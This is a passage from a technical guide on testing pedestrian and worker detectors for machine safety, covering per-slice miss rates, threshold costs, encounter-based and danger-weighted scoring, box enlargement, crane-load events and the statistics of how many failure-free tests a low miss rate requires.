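A slice is a set of test examples that share a property and are scored as a group. Two large studies show how much scores can differ between slices. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on four collections of street images. The table gives averages over each study's detectors. The averages from *Beyond Overall Accuracy* are for a confidence threshold of 0.25.

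| Property | Slices to score | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Bands out to the distance at which the machine must react | Gauerhof and colleagues' detector had an average miss rate of 47 percent for people 50 to 75 pixels tall and 8 percent at 100 to 200 pixels |
| Occlusion | Amount hidden, and which part of the body | A hidden leg joint or hip raised the miss rate by 21 points, a hidden arm joint or shoulder by 12 (Khoshkdahan and colleagues) |
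| Posture | Standing, walking, bending, crouching, sitting, lying | Detectors missed people with straight, closed legs 7 points more often than others (Khoshkdahan and colleagues) |
| Clothing | High-visibility, dark, rainwear, colours close to the background | Low contrast can hide a person's outline |
| Carried objects | Tools, boxes, umbrellas, carts | Large loads cover the body |
| Age | Children and adults, where children may be present | See below |
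| Skin tone | Lighter and darker, by day and by night | See below |
| Lighting | Daylight, low sun, dusk, lamps, darkness | Detectors missed 19 percent of adults by day and 38 percent at night (Li and colleagues) |

Miss rates were about 5 points lower for people with bent elbows, a common pose when carrying things or holding a phone. That result does not cover loads big enough to hide the body. Detectors missed people more often when they were seen from the side than from the front or back, and a pedestrian crossing in front of a car usually appears side-on.

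Extra training can help one slice and harm another. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained the small YOLOv12 model further on pedestrian images, the differences by leg and arm position shrank, but the gap between side and back views grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points. A team should therefore score every slice again after retraining.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not score crouching or lying people separately, though both postures are important around forklifts and cranes. Ordinary recordings contain few examples, so the team will usually have to stage them, with volunteers beside a stationary machine and with dummies when the machine moves. Each slice of the test set also needs enough separate encounters to estimate its miss rate.

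### Differences by age and skin tone

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that detectors were clearly worse at detecting children. Li and colleagues tested eight newer detectors, four of them general (including YOLOX, from the YOLO family) and four built for pedestrians. Two annotators independently labelled people as children or adults, and a third person helped settle disagreements. The researchers included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, and counted a person as detected if the IoU was above 0.5.

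| Group | People labelled | Average miss rate | YOLOX miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| Children | 591 | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| Lighter skin | 2,724 | 30.2% | 5.2% |
| Darker skin | 789 | 29.7% | 3.8% |

Every detector missed children more often than adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and collection. This is strong evidence of a large gap, although 591 children are too few for precise rates in each condition. Li and colleagues suggest that children's smaller bounding boxes may be the cause, but they did not compare children and adults of equal height in the image. That comparison would help developers find a remedy. For the safety evaluation, the team should compare children and adults at equal distance, because a car needs the same distance to stop for either.

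The results on skin tone are mixed. Li and colleagues' study found an average difference of only 0.4 points, and three of the four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. Its skin-tone labels all came from one American collection. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 2.8 percent lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light, and *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reports that face detectors tend to do worse on darker skin. Detecting faces is a different task, and none of these results predicts how another detector will behave on a particular site. Khoshkdahan and colleagues' 2025 study extended the work to YOLOv12 but measured posture and occlusion, not age or skin tone, so a team using a current model has to measure those differences itself.

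### What synthetic images can add

Synthetic test images come from a simulator, a generative AI model or changes to real photographs, and can show scenes too dangerous to stage. *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection* (2026) presents 55 generated clips of construction sites, 27 of which show unsafe situations with workers under a crane's load. The clips contain thousands of frames but only 55 scenes, and just one is dim or at night. Synthetic data therefore needs the same checks for completeness as real recordings.

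Altered photographs let a team change one condition at a time. In Hawkins's example, the team added missing weather conditions to photographs, using a simple mathematical model for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, then inspected samples of the results. The chosen sign detector met the required mAP of 0.9 up to a haze strength of 0.5. The team would need photographs taken in real fog to convert that setting into metres of visibility. An altered copy must also stay in the same data split as its original, or it becomes another source of leakage.

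Schnitzer and colleagues propose two checks on whether synthetic images are realistic enough. The first compares the model's score on real and synthetic images with similar content, and the second compares the network's internal activity on both. Even if the results agree on ordinary scenes, they may not agree on a worker under a falling load, because there may be no real images of that to compare.

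A miss on a synthetic image is a good reason to look for the same weakness in real recordings. A successful detection is weaker evidence of how the detector will perform on site, because the generator may leave out blur, dirt, glare or odd postures that cause misses there. Synthetic images also cannot show how often a dangerous scene occurs. The team should report results on synthetic images separately and estimate the miss rate in operation from real encounters.

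## Counting the misses that matter

Once the test images have reliable labels, the evaluator has to decide which errors to count. Benchmark scores give every labelled person equal weight, but a forklift must stop for a worker three metres ahead and can ignore one at the far end of the hall.

Suppose the test images show 100 people, 20 of them within 10 metres of the truck. Detectors A and B each find 90 people, with equally tight boxes and no false alarms.

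| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby people missed | 1 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Distant people missed | 9 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| AP for "person" | 0.90 | 0.90 |

AP depends on how many people a detector finds and where its false alarms fall in the ranking, but not on which people it finds. "Person" is the only class here, so mAP equals AP. Both detectors have an mAP of 0.90, but B misses nearby workers six times as often as A.

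### Setting the confidence threshold

AP summarises all confidence thresholds, but the machine runs at one. The team can compare thresholds by their expected cost:

cost per shift = missed encounters × cost of a miss + false stops × cost of a false stop.

An encounter is one continuous episode in which a person is present and the machine must react. The expected harm from a miss is the harm from a collision multiplied by the chance that nothing else prevents it. Suppose a forklift brakes when its detector reports a person, and its driver would overlook one person in 1,000. If a collision is as bad as a million false stops, a miss is as bad as 1,000 false stops. The forklift has 160 encounters per shift, and the team measures the following on its validation set. The last two columns give the total harm, expressed in false stops.

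| Threshold | Missed encounters per shift | False stops per shift | Cost if a miss equals 10 false stops | Cost if a miss equals 1,000 false stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 12 | 13.6 | 172 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 4 | 7.2 | 324 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 | 9.0 | 801 |

A threshold of 0.25 is the best of the three only if a miss is as bad as about 6 to 50 false stops. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false stops, the lowest threshold is best, and the team should try even lower ones.

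A detector with a low total cost must still meet the limit set in the hazard analysis. At a threshold of 0.10, it misses 1 encounter in 1,000, which is 20 times the limit of 5 in 100,000 calculated earlier for a truck with such a driver. The team has to lower the threshold until the detector meets the limit. If that causes too many false stops for the site, the detector is unsuitable.

If confidence scores were true probabilities, the best threshold for a single box would be the harm from a false alarm divided by the combined harm from a false alarm and a miss. If a miss were 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold would be about 0.001. The 0.25 threshold in Ultralytics' demonstration suits a use in which a miss is only three times as harmful. A default setting may therefore fit a safety function poorly, though the team still needs measured error rates.

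The team should set the confidence threshold before the final test. Otherwise, they could keep lowering it until the detector finds every worker in the test set.

### Boxes, frames and encounters

Counting misses per worker instead of per image can change a detector's miss rate from under 2 percent to 50 percent. Suppose a camera takes 30 images per second. One worker stands near a truck for a minute, and the detector finds that worker in every image. During that minute, a second worker steps out from behind a rack for one second, and the detector misses this worker throughout.

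| Unit | What counts as a miss | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | One person in one image | 30 of 1,830 | 1.6% |
| Frame | An image in which the detector misses anybody | 30 of 1,800 | 1.7% |
| Encounter | A person the detector does not report in time | 1 of 2 | 50% |

Counting missed boxes or frames gives the most weight to people who stay in view longest, and they are often the easiest to detect. The hazard analysis sets a limit on dangerous failures per hour, and only the count of missed encounters converts directly into that unit.

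As with the aircraft signs, a frame miss rate does not show whether misses come in runs. Suppose the truck's software stops tracking a person after five missed frames in a row, and the detector misses 10 percent of frames. If misses are independent, the probability of missing the person in five given frames is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the detector always either finds the person in all five frames or misses them in all five, the probability is 10 percent, 10,000 times higher.

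Real video lies between these extremes, and the team can measure where by counting how often a miss in one image is followed by a miss in the next. If that happens 60 percent of the time, regardless of what happened in earlier images, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.6⁴, or 1.3 percent.

To score encounters, the team has to write down several rules before the test:

- The encounter begins when the person enters the area where the machine must react.
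- The deadline is the last moment at which braking still prevents contact.
- The detector succeeds if its output meets the machine's actual stopping rule, such as three consecutive detections, before the deadline.
- A person who disappears behind a pallet and returns starts a new encounter only after a stated gap.

The team should also count false alarms by event, since a phantom box that lasts for 30 images causes only one false stop. Frame counts are still useful to developers, who need to know which images the detector failed on. Scoring by encounter gives far fewer independent results than there are images, so the measured rate is more uncertain.

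### Weighting misses by danger

Some researchers keep the usual recall formula but give dangerous objects more weight. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object three weights between 0 and 1. They are based on its distance from the vehicle, how close it will pass if neither changes speed or direction, and how soon it will reach that closest point. Each weight is

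1 − (value ÷ limit)²,

and falls to 0 at the limit, which the evaluator chooses. The combined weight is

1 − (1 − distance weight) × (1 − trajectory weight) × (1 − time weight),

so one high weight is enough to make an object important. The safety-weighted recall is then

sum of the predicted weights of detected objects ÷ sum of the true weights of all objects,

with a maximum of 1. The predicted weights use the positions and speeds that the detector reports, and the true weights use the labels.

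In this example, one pedestrian is about to cross ahead of a car, and the car is driving away from another pedestrian behind it. The limits below come from one of Ceccarelli and Montecchi's illustrations.

| | Pedestrian ahead | Pedestrian behind |
|---|---|---|
| Distance now (limit 30 m) | 10 m, weight 0.89 | 28 m, weight 0.13 |
| Closest distance to come (limit 20 m) | 1 m, weight 0.998 | Moving apart, weight 0 |
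| Time until then (limit 8 s) | 2 s, weight 0.94 | Moving apart, weight 0 |
| Combined weight | 1.00 | 0.13 |

A detector that finds only one of the two pedestrians has an ordinary recall of 50 percent, whichever one it misses. If its position estimates are exact, its safety-weighted recall is 89 percent when it misses the pedestrian behind and 11 percent when it misses the one ahead.

Because the formula uses predicted weights, a detector can raise its score by misjudging distance. If it misses the pedestrian ahead and places the other one 15 metres away instead of 28, that second pedestrian's predicted weight rises to 0.75 and the score rises from 11 to 66 percent. Using true weights throughout prevents this and also makes the measure usable for YOLO models, which report neither distance nor speed.

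Ceccarelli and Montecchi applied their measures to nine detectors, seven that used laser scans and two that used only cameras. They counted only cars, in 150 recorded sequences from nuScenes. They combined safety-weighted recall with a similarly weighted precision into a new average precision, and calculated it for 1,500 combinations of the three limits. When a detection had to lie within half a metre of the true position, the ranking of the detectors differed from the ordinary AP ranking in 567 of the 1,500 combinations. With a tolerance of four metres, it differed in 1,425.

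Many of the reordered detectors were nearly tied. In one setting, the top detector led the runner-up by 0.722 to 0.717 on ordinary AP but trailed it by 0.7895 to 0.7903 on the weighted score. With the half-metre tolerance, the two camera-only detectors stayed at the bottom in every combination. The weights are more informative in single scenes. One camera-only detector missed a car right beside the vehicle, with a weight of 0.98, and several distant cars with a weight of 0, all of which ordinary recall counts equally.

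Danger weights could also help decide which low-scoring boxes to keep. In one example from *Object criticality for safer navigation* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024), a detector found a nearby bus but scored it below the threshold of 0.55, so the route planner never received it. When the researchers kept every box with a high danger weight, whatever its confidence score, the planner received the bus and the planned path improved. Over ten sequences, however, this rule also let through many nonexistent objects, and planned paths moved further, on average, from those the planner chose with perfect information. A lower threshold for dangerous positions may still be worthwhile, but the team has to count the extra false stops it causes.

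### Collision zones and criticality labels

Other metrics mark a zone in which a miss could lead to a collision. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) predict where each road user will be over the car's braking time plus 10 percent. If the detector misses a road user who comes within a set safety distance, they multiply the image's score by a factor that depends on the likely injury. The factor is 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death. They first presented the metric at a conference in 2020 and put the paper online in December 2025.

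In one street scene, a detector found five of nine objects and raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100 percent. But it missed a cyclist in the collision zone, which reduced its safety score to 0. The safety score can also reverse a ranking based on mAP. On real driving videos, YOLOv3 had a lower mAP than Faster R-CNN (0.51 versus 0.64) but a higher safety score (0.48 versus 0.46).

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, December 2025) proposes another metric, which multiplies an object's criticality (how necessary it is to detect) by the severity of a possible collision. Pedestrians can turn suddenly, so the metric gives the full criticality of 1 to any pedestrian within four seconds' walk of the car, about 5 to 6 metres. The most serious miss in a scene counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, and the next most serious counts four times as much. The metric also scores how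 well the system detects lanes.

The team tried the metric on 159 simulated accidents. In one, a car approached from the left and the detector never reported it. The object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the cars converged, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. Across all the accidents, mean recall was 95 percent, but the object safety score fell as low as 0.019. The detectors were statistical models with artificial errors, so the results show that the metric reacts to dangerous misses as intended but don't measure how often real detectors make them.

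All these measures need a rule for deciding who is in danger. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, September 2026) gives each of 5.46 million simulated objects two labels, each marking it as critical or not. One label requires three existing danger measures to agree, and the other depends on whether the object could reach the car's path.

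Time to collision, the most common danger measure, identified only 3 percent of the critical pedestrians. It is calculated as if people keep walking in the same direction, so it excludes someone on the kerb who could turn into the road. A new rule for pedestrians found 45 percent, and 96 percent of those it flagged were critical. An evaluator who used this rule to choose which misses to count would still leave out more than half of the critical pedestrians. The rule and one of the two sets of labels are also based on the same reasoning about where people could walk, so some of the agreement between them comes from that overlap.

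The same researchers trained statistical models to predict criticality for all road users. The best, a random forest, found 94 percent of critical objects with 93 percent precision. However, they chose each model's decision threshold on the test set, which makes these results better than they would be on new data.

### Are the weights arbitrary?

Critics can object that such scores turn debatable judgements into a number that looks objective. Gamerdinger and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that criticality has no standard definition. In *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024) give each pedestrian a weight during training, based two thirds on collision time and one third on distance. A pedestrian with a distance weight of 0.9 and no predicted collision therefore gets a total weight of 0.3, whereas Ceccarelli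 and Montecchi's formula gives 0.9.

*EPSM* gives a missed child less weight than a missed adult in the same place, which few people would defend. Its formula for pedestrian deaths increases the weight with age because older people are more likely to die when a car hits them. The verbal ratings are also inconsistent. Volk and colleagues call a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good", but it is "bad" under the same research group's later metric. A developer could also search 1,500 combinations of limits for one that ranks its own detector first.

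The usual defence of weighting misses is that ordinary recall has weights too. It treats a person 5 metres away and one 100 metres away as equally important, which is harder to justify than most alternatives. Researchers can also check a set of weights against collisions. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares several scores with the collision rate in driving simulations. The correlation, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.699 for mAP and 0.925 for a score that penalises boxes that leave part of an object uncovered or place it too far away.

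They also trained a driving system to give priority to the near side of objects. Its planned paths collided in 0.078 percent of cases instead of 0.111 percent, a drop of nearly 30 percent, while its ordinary detection score fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5. This is good evidence that a system can drive more safely even with a lower benchmark score. Both results concern 3D detectors for cars, so they do not validate particular weights for a forklift or a crane.

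A weighted score can help a team choose between detectors if the team fixes the weights in advance and checks whether other reasonable weights would change the choice. It is unsuitable as a pass mark because nobody can convert a score of 0.9 into dangerous failures per hour. To decide whether a detector passes, the team should count every missed encounter inside a reaction zone calculated from the machine's movement.

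Suppose a truck travels at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react and slows by 2 metres per second every second. It covers 1 metre before braking and 1 metre while braking. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.4 metres in the same 1.5 seconds. The zone must therefore reach at least 4.4 metres ahead of the truck, plus a safety margin. The team can justify each of these numbers by measurement. Every person missed within the zone counts as one miss.

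### When a loose box is a hazard

A box that covers half a worker does no harm if the machine stops whenever it detects anybody, but the box's position matters if the machine steers around people or stops only for those in its path. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) consider a vehicle that treats everything outside the boxes as free space. If a detection counts as correct when its IoU is above 0.5, a box that covers only 60 percent of a pedestrian can pass, although the vehicle could hit the uncovered part. A box far larger than the pedestrian can count as a miss, although the vehicle would keep clear. They therefore define a detection as safe only if the box contains the whole labelled pedestrian.

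The direction of the error also matters. Liao and colleagues show two boxes with the same IoU for a truck ahead, one too near and one too far. The box that is too far leaves the back of the truck uncovered, where the car would hit it.

Cheng and colleagues propose enlarging every predicted box before the vehicle uses it. They measure how much each predicted box in the training images would have to grow to contain its label, then apply the largest width and height factors to all boxes. In their example, these are 1.9 and 1.2. When they checked their proof with theorem-proving software, it failed until they added the assumption that the labels themselves cover the pedestrians. The proof also assumes that the detector behaves in use exactly as it does on the training images, which they call an extremely strong condition. Detectors usually fit their training images best, so a team should measure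 the factors on other data.

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, calculated the worst case instead. Imagine a box of the correct height that covers only the left half of a person, so its IoU is 0.5. The box grows evenly around its own centre and reaches the person's right side only when it is three times as wide. In general,

required enlargement = (2 − IoU) ÷ IoU.

An IoU of 0.9 requires a factor of only 1.22. Schuster and colleagues compared the formula with the output of YOLOv5s, a small YOLO model, on simulated street images. Among car boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, the width factor needed averaged 1.075 and was at most 2.26, so the formula's worst case of 3 is very cautious for most boxes.

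A safety margin in the vehicle's path planning reduces the enlargement needed. With 50 centimetres of clearance on each side, the enlargement factor falls by 1 divided by the object's greatest width in metres. It drops from 3 to 2 for a person at most 1 metre wide, but only to 2.87 for a long car seen at an angle, which can appear 7.43 metres wide.

Larger boxes cause more false stops. At a factor of 3, a box 60 centimetres wide gains 60 centimetres on each side, and a truck would stop for workers who are clear of its path. On a train passing a crowded platform, false stops could make the system unusable. Enlarging boxes also doesn't help when the detector draws no box around a person, so the team still has to count those misses separately.

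### Scoring hazardous events under a crane

The hazard to a worker under a crane depends on where the worker is relative to the load and for how long. In *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection*, Singh and Seif define an unsafe event as a worker standing in the fall zone of a suspended load for at least one second, or 15 consecutive frames. They score each of their 55 generated clips once, as safe or unsafe.

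The system they tested works in four steps:

1. YOLO-World, a YOLO model that finds objects from a written description, detects people and hoisted loads. Its confidence threshold is 0.15, which favours recall.
2. The software treats a load as suspended if its lower edge is higher in the image than a nearby worker's feet by more than 12 percent of that worker's height.
3. It draws a fall zone that widens towards the ground, because a swinging load drifts sideways as it falls.
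4. It raises an alarm if a worker is in the zone in at least 10 of 15 frames, after filling gaps of one or two frames.

The system caught 23 of the 27 unsafe events, a recall of 85 percent. It also raised an alarm in 21 of the 28 safe clips. Singh and Seif's main measure is the F2 score, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. The system scored 0.757, while an alarm that sounded in every clip would have scored 0.83. Because a useless alarm can get a high combined score, an evaluator should report missed events and false alarms separately.

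The experiment also shows that box counts and event counts can be only loosely linked. Singh and Seif disguised the workers to protect their privacy and ran the system again. When they pixelated the workers, the detector kept only 63 percent of its original boxes, but the system still caught 23 events because boxes remained in enough frames to trigger the alarm. When they blurred the workers, the detector kept 41 percent of the boxes and the system caught 20 events.

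Many of the remaining errors involved the load. In some clips the detector missed a load whose hook was out of sight, and in others it put the load's lower edge too close to the ground, so the software classified the load as not suspended. A test that measured only recall for people would have missed both problems. Some false alarms occurred because a worker well in front of or behind the load appeared to be under it in the flat image.

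Event scoring depends on people agreeing about what happened. Two annotators judged each clip, and their agreement was only 0.308 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so a third person had to settle the disputes. Staged trials can avoid much of this uncertainty by recording the actual positions of the load and the workers, or dummies in their place. They can also record when the alarm sounds, whereas the clip test counts an alarm at any moment as a success, even one too late for the worker to move away.

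## How many tests a low miss rate needs

A detector that misses 2 people in 100 still has a 13 percent chance of finding everyone in a test of 100 encounters. A test with no misses therefore makes high miss rates implausible but doesn't prove that the rate is zero. The evaluator has to calculate the highest miss rate that is still plausible.

### The rule of three

If a detector's true miss rate is *p* and the encounters are independent, the chance that it misses nobody in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

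(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

By the rule of three, if a detector misses no one in n encounters, its miss rate is at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. The exact calculation requires 299 encounters with no miss to support a miss rate of at most 1 percent, and 2,995 to support 0.1 percent. The 95 percent means that a detector that misses more than 1 percent of people will pass the 299-encounter test less than one time in 20. It is not the probability that a detector that passed has a miss rate of at most 1 percent.

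A few misses considerably raise the number of tests needed. The table uses the Clopper-Pearson formula, which Thumm and colleagues also use for their robot system. In a spreadsheet, the upper bound on the miss rate after *k* misses in *n* tests is BETA.INV(0.95, *k* + 1, *n* − *k*).

| Misses in the test | Upper bound after 299 encounters | Encounters needed to support 1% | Encounters needed to support 0.1% |
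|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 | 6,294 |

The team has to choose a row before the test. If it plans 299 encounters but extends the test to 473 after one miss, a detector that misses exactly 1 percent of people has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent, because it gets two attempts.

The test in the top row, which permits no misses in 299 encounters, needs fewer recordings but fails many good detectors. A detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 has a tenth of the miss rate that a 1 percent limit allows, yet it has a 26 percent chance of failing this test. Its chance of failing is under 3 percent if the test uses 628 encounters and permits two misses.

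Each slice needs its own encounters, so testing more slices raises the total number required. If a safety argument relies on several results at once, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* recommends dividing the permitted error probability by the number of results. With ten slices, each is allowed an error probability of 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent, and therefore needs 528 encounters instead of 299.

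### Why frames are not independent tests

Because successive frames look alike and misses come in runs, each extra frame of the same person adds little information. The design effect, a correction from survey statistics, measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of frames per encounter and *r* is the correlation between misses in two frames of the same encounter. The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the detector always finds or misses the person in every frame.

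Suppose a test has 1,000 encounters of 30 frames each, and *r* is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 30,000 frames provide about as much information as 1,900 independent ones. If the detector misses nobody, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the per-frame miss rate of 0.16 percent, instead of the 0.01 percent it would give if all 30,000 frames were independent. For the rate of missed encounters, *n* is 1,000 and the upper bound is 0.3 percent.

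Filming each person for longer hardly helps, because an encounter can't provide more information than 1 ÷ *r* independent frames. If the correlation *r* is 0.5, 1,800 frames of a worker standing in view for a minute provide only as much information as two independent frames.

A team can estimate *r* from earlier tests that contain misses. Suppose the detector misses 10 percent of all frames, but when it misses one frame, it also misses 55 percent of the others in that encounter. Then *r* is (0.55 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 0.5. A test without misses gives no estimate of *r*, so the team should just count encounters.

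Encounters can depend on each other too. If 20 volunteers each walk past a truck 50 times and *r* between one volunteer's walks is only 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, and the 1,000 encounters give about as much information as 170 independent ones. Recruiting more volunteers then helps more than asking the same ones to walk past again.

Whether a dataset is large enough can depend on whether frames or whole recorded sequences are counted as independent samples. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* examined whether thresholds for laser-based car detection still kept false detections within a limit after a change of distance, weather or dataset. It reached a verdict in 168 of 240 cases when counting frames, but in only 5 when counting sequences. The validation data held 150 sequences from nuScenes and 45 from KITTI, another driving dataset, both fewer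 than the 299 needed for a 1 percent limit. Even the 150 nuScenes sequences may not all be independent, since several can come from one drive, with the same car and weather.

Thumm and colleagues faced a similar overlap. Their software predicts a worker's movement from the last 50 poses, and successive predictions share 49 of them. They measured how long errors stayed correlated and reduced the sample size accordingly before calculating an upper bound.

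### What testing alone cannot show

The rule of three also works for hours of operation. After *T* hours without a dangerous failure, the upper bound is about 3 ÷ *T* failures per hour. A machine has to run for 30 million hours without such a failure to support a rate of 1 in 10 million per hour, the upper limit for performance level e. One machine running day and night would take about 3,400 years, and a fleet of 100 would take 34 years. If one failure occurs, the total rises to 47 million hours.

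The limits calculated earlier for individual systems vary widely in how testable they are:

| System | Permitted failures | Failure-free test needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft sign detector that alerts the crew | 2 in 10,000 taxi operations | 15,000 taxi operations |
| Warehouse truck with a driver | 5 in 100,000 encounters | 60,000 encounters, or 3,000 hours |
| Driverless warehouse truck at level d | 5 in 100 million encounters | 60 million encounters, or 3 million hours |

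Two papers from 1993 set out this problem for software in general. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail in one of a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

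Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which combines test results with earlier beliefs. If an observer starts with no beliefs about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is one half. An even chance of running for a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing.

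Correcting each failure as it appears does not avoid the problem. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total test time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated mean time between failures grew less than fourfold, because the frequent faults surfaced early and the remaining ones were rare. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and only a long failure-free run afterwards can rule that out. Retraining a detector carries the same risk, as the trade-offs between slices show, so a team can't add the encounters from before retraining to those from after it.

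Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their billion-mission target takes over a million years for a system with ten inputs per second, but 16 days for one with a single input per month. Detectors partly fit this exception. At a tenth of a second each, a computer could process 60 million recorded encounters in about 70 days. But somebody would first have to record 60 million independent encounters and label the people in them, because replaying the same recordings adds no information.

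### Prior evidence, stratified testing and staged exposure

What a team can show depends on the system and on the evidence it can obtain, so none of this sets one numerical limit for every system. Others have cited the 1993 paper for a ceiling of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject that reading. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. He warns that where it is possible, a team that merely follows a standard may overlook ways to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

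Prior evidence, such as the record of the same developer's earlier detectors, can reduce the amount of testing needed, depending on how strong that record is. If all eight earlier detectors met their targets and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a 9 in 10 chance of meeting its own. This assumes that the new detector resembles the old ones, which is doubtful if it has a new architecture or will be used at a new site.

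Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, want safety arguments to state how confident experts are in their claims. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a detector misses fewer than 1 person in 100,000. If nothing is known about the miss rate when the expert is wrong, the detector might miss everyone in that case, so the overall probability of a miss could be as high as about 1 in 100.

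Testing is good at reducing doubt about whether a detector has a high miss rate. If an expert sees a 1 percent chance that the detector misses at least 1 person in 100, then 299 encounters without a miss reduce that chance to about 1 in 2,000. These encounters provide almost no support for a claimed miss rate of 1 in 100,000, which still depends on the expert's reasons for believing it.

Stratified testing means testing each condition separately, which covers rare conditions with far fewer encounters. If 1 percent of encounters involve a crouching worker, a team would need about 300,000 ordinary encounters to collect 2,995 crouching ones, but it can stage 2,995 directly. If the detector misses none of them, crouching workers add at most 1 miss per 100,000 encounters to the overall rate. A detector that meets the limit in every condition also meets it if the mix of conditions changes, as long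 as each condition on site resembles its test. Stratification doesn't reduce the testing needed for common conditions, so a driverless truck that may miss only 5 people in 100 million must still be tested on tens of millions of ordinary encounters.

With staged exposure, the team starts where a miss does little harm and relaxes the restrictions as evidence accumulates. The team needs an independent record of who was present, because the detector's log omits anyone it missed. Ten trucks with drivers, each meeting 20 people an hour, reach 60,000 encounters in 300 hours, or about eight working weeks. Reaching the number needed for a driverless truck would take 100 such trucks 15 years, with each working 2,000 hours a year. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some systems may begin with looser requirements, provided that the decision is openly about acceptable risk and nobody overstates the technical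 evidence to justify it.

A team can also split a failure into steps and intensively test the step that is easiest to test. Thumm and colleagues did this by simulating contacts instead of running a robot for millions of hours. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 2011 that when simulated tests are very large, the main doubt is whether the test software itself is correct.

### Conformal prediction for undersized boxes

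Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to add a safety margin to a model's output, without any assumption about how the model works. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, applied it to boxes around railway signals. The basic method has four steps:

1. Set aside *n* labelled objects that the detector found and that played no part in its training. These form the calibration set.
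2. For each object, measure how many pixels the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the true box.
3. Sort these numbers and take the one at position (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the tolerated share of failures.
4. In operation, enlarge every box by that many pixels on each side.

With 99 calibration objects and an *α* of 10 percent, the margin is the 90th smallest number. If the next object's number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the enlarged box contains the object.

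Andéol and colleagues took 3,414 images with 3,508 signals from videos of 41 French railway lines. They tested three detectors with an *α* of 10 percent and a confidence threshold of 0.3. They also trained two of the detectors further on signals. The table shows how many times longer the boxes' sides became on average, first to contain 90 percent of the signals the detector found, then to contain an average of 90 percent of all signals in an image.

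| Detector | AP | Enlargement for detected signals | Enlargement for all signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, as supplied | 0.23 | 1.35 | Impossible |
| YOLOv5m, trained further | 0.36 | 1.33 | 13.06 |
| DETR, as supplied | 0.29 | 1.81 | Impossible |
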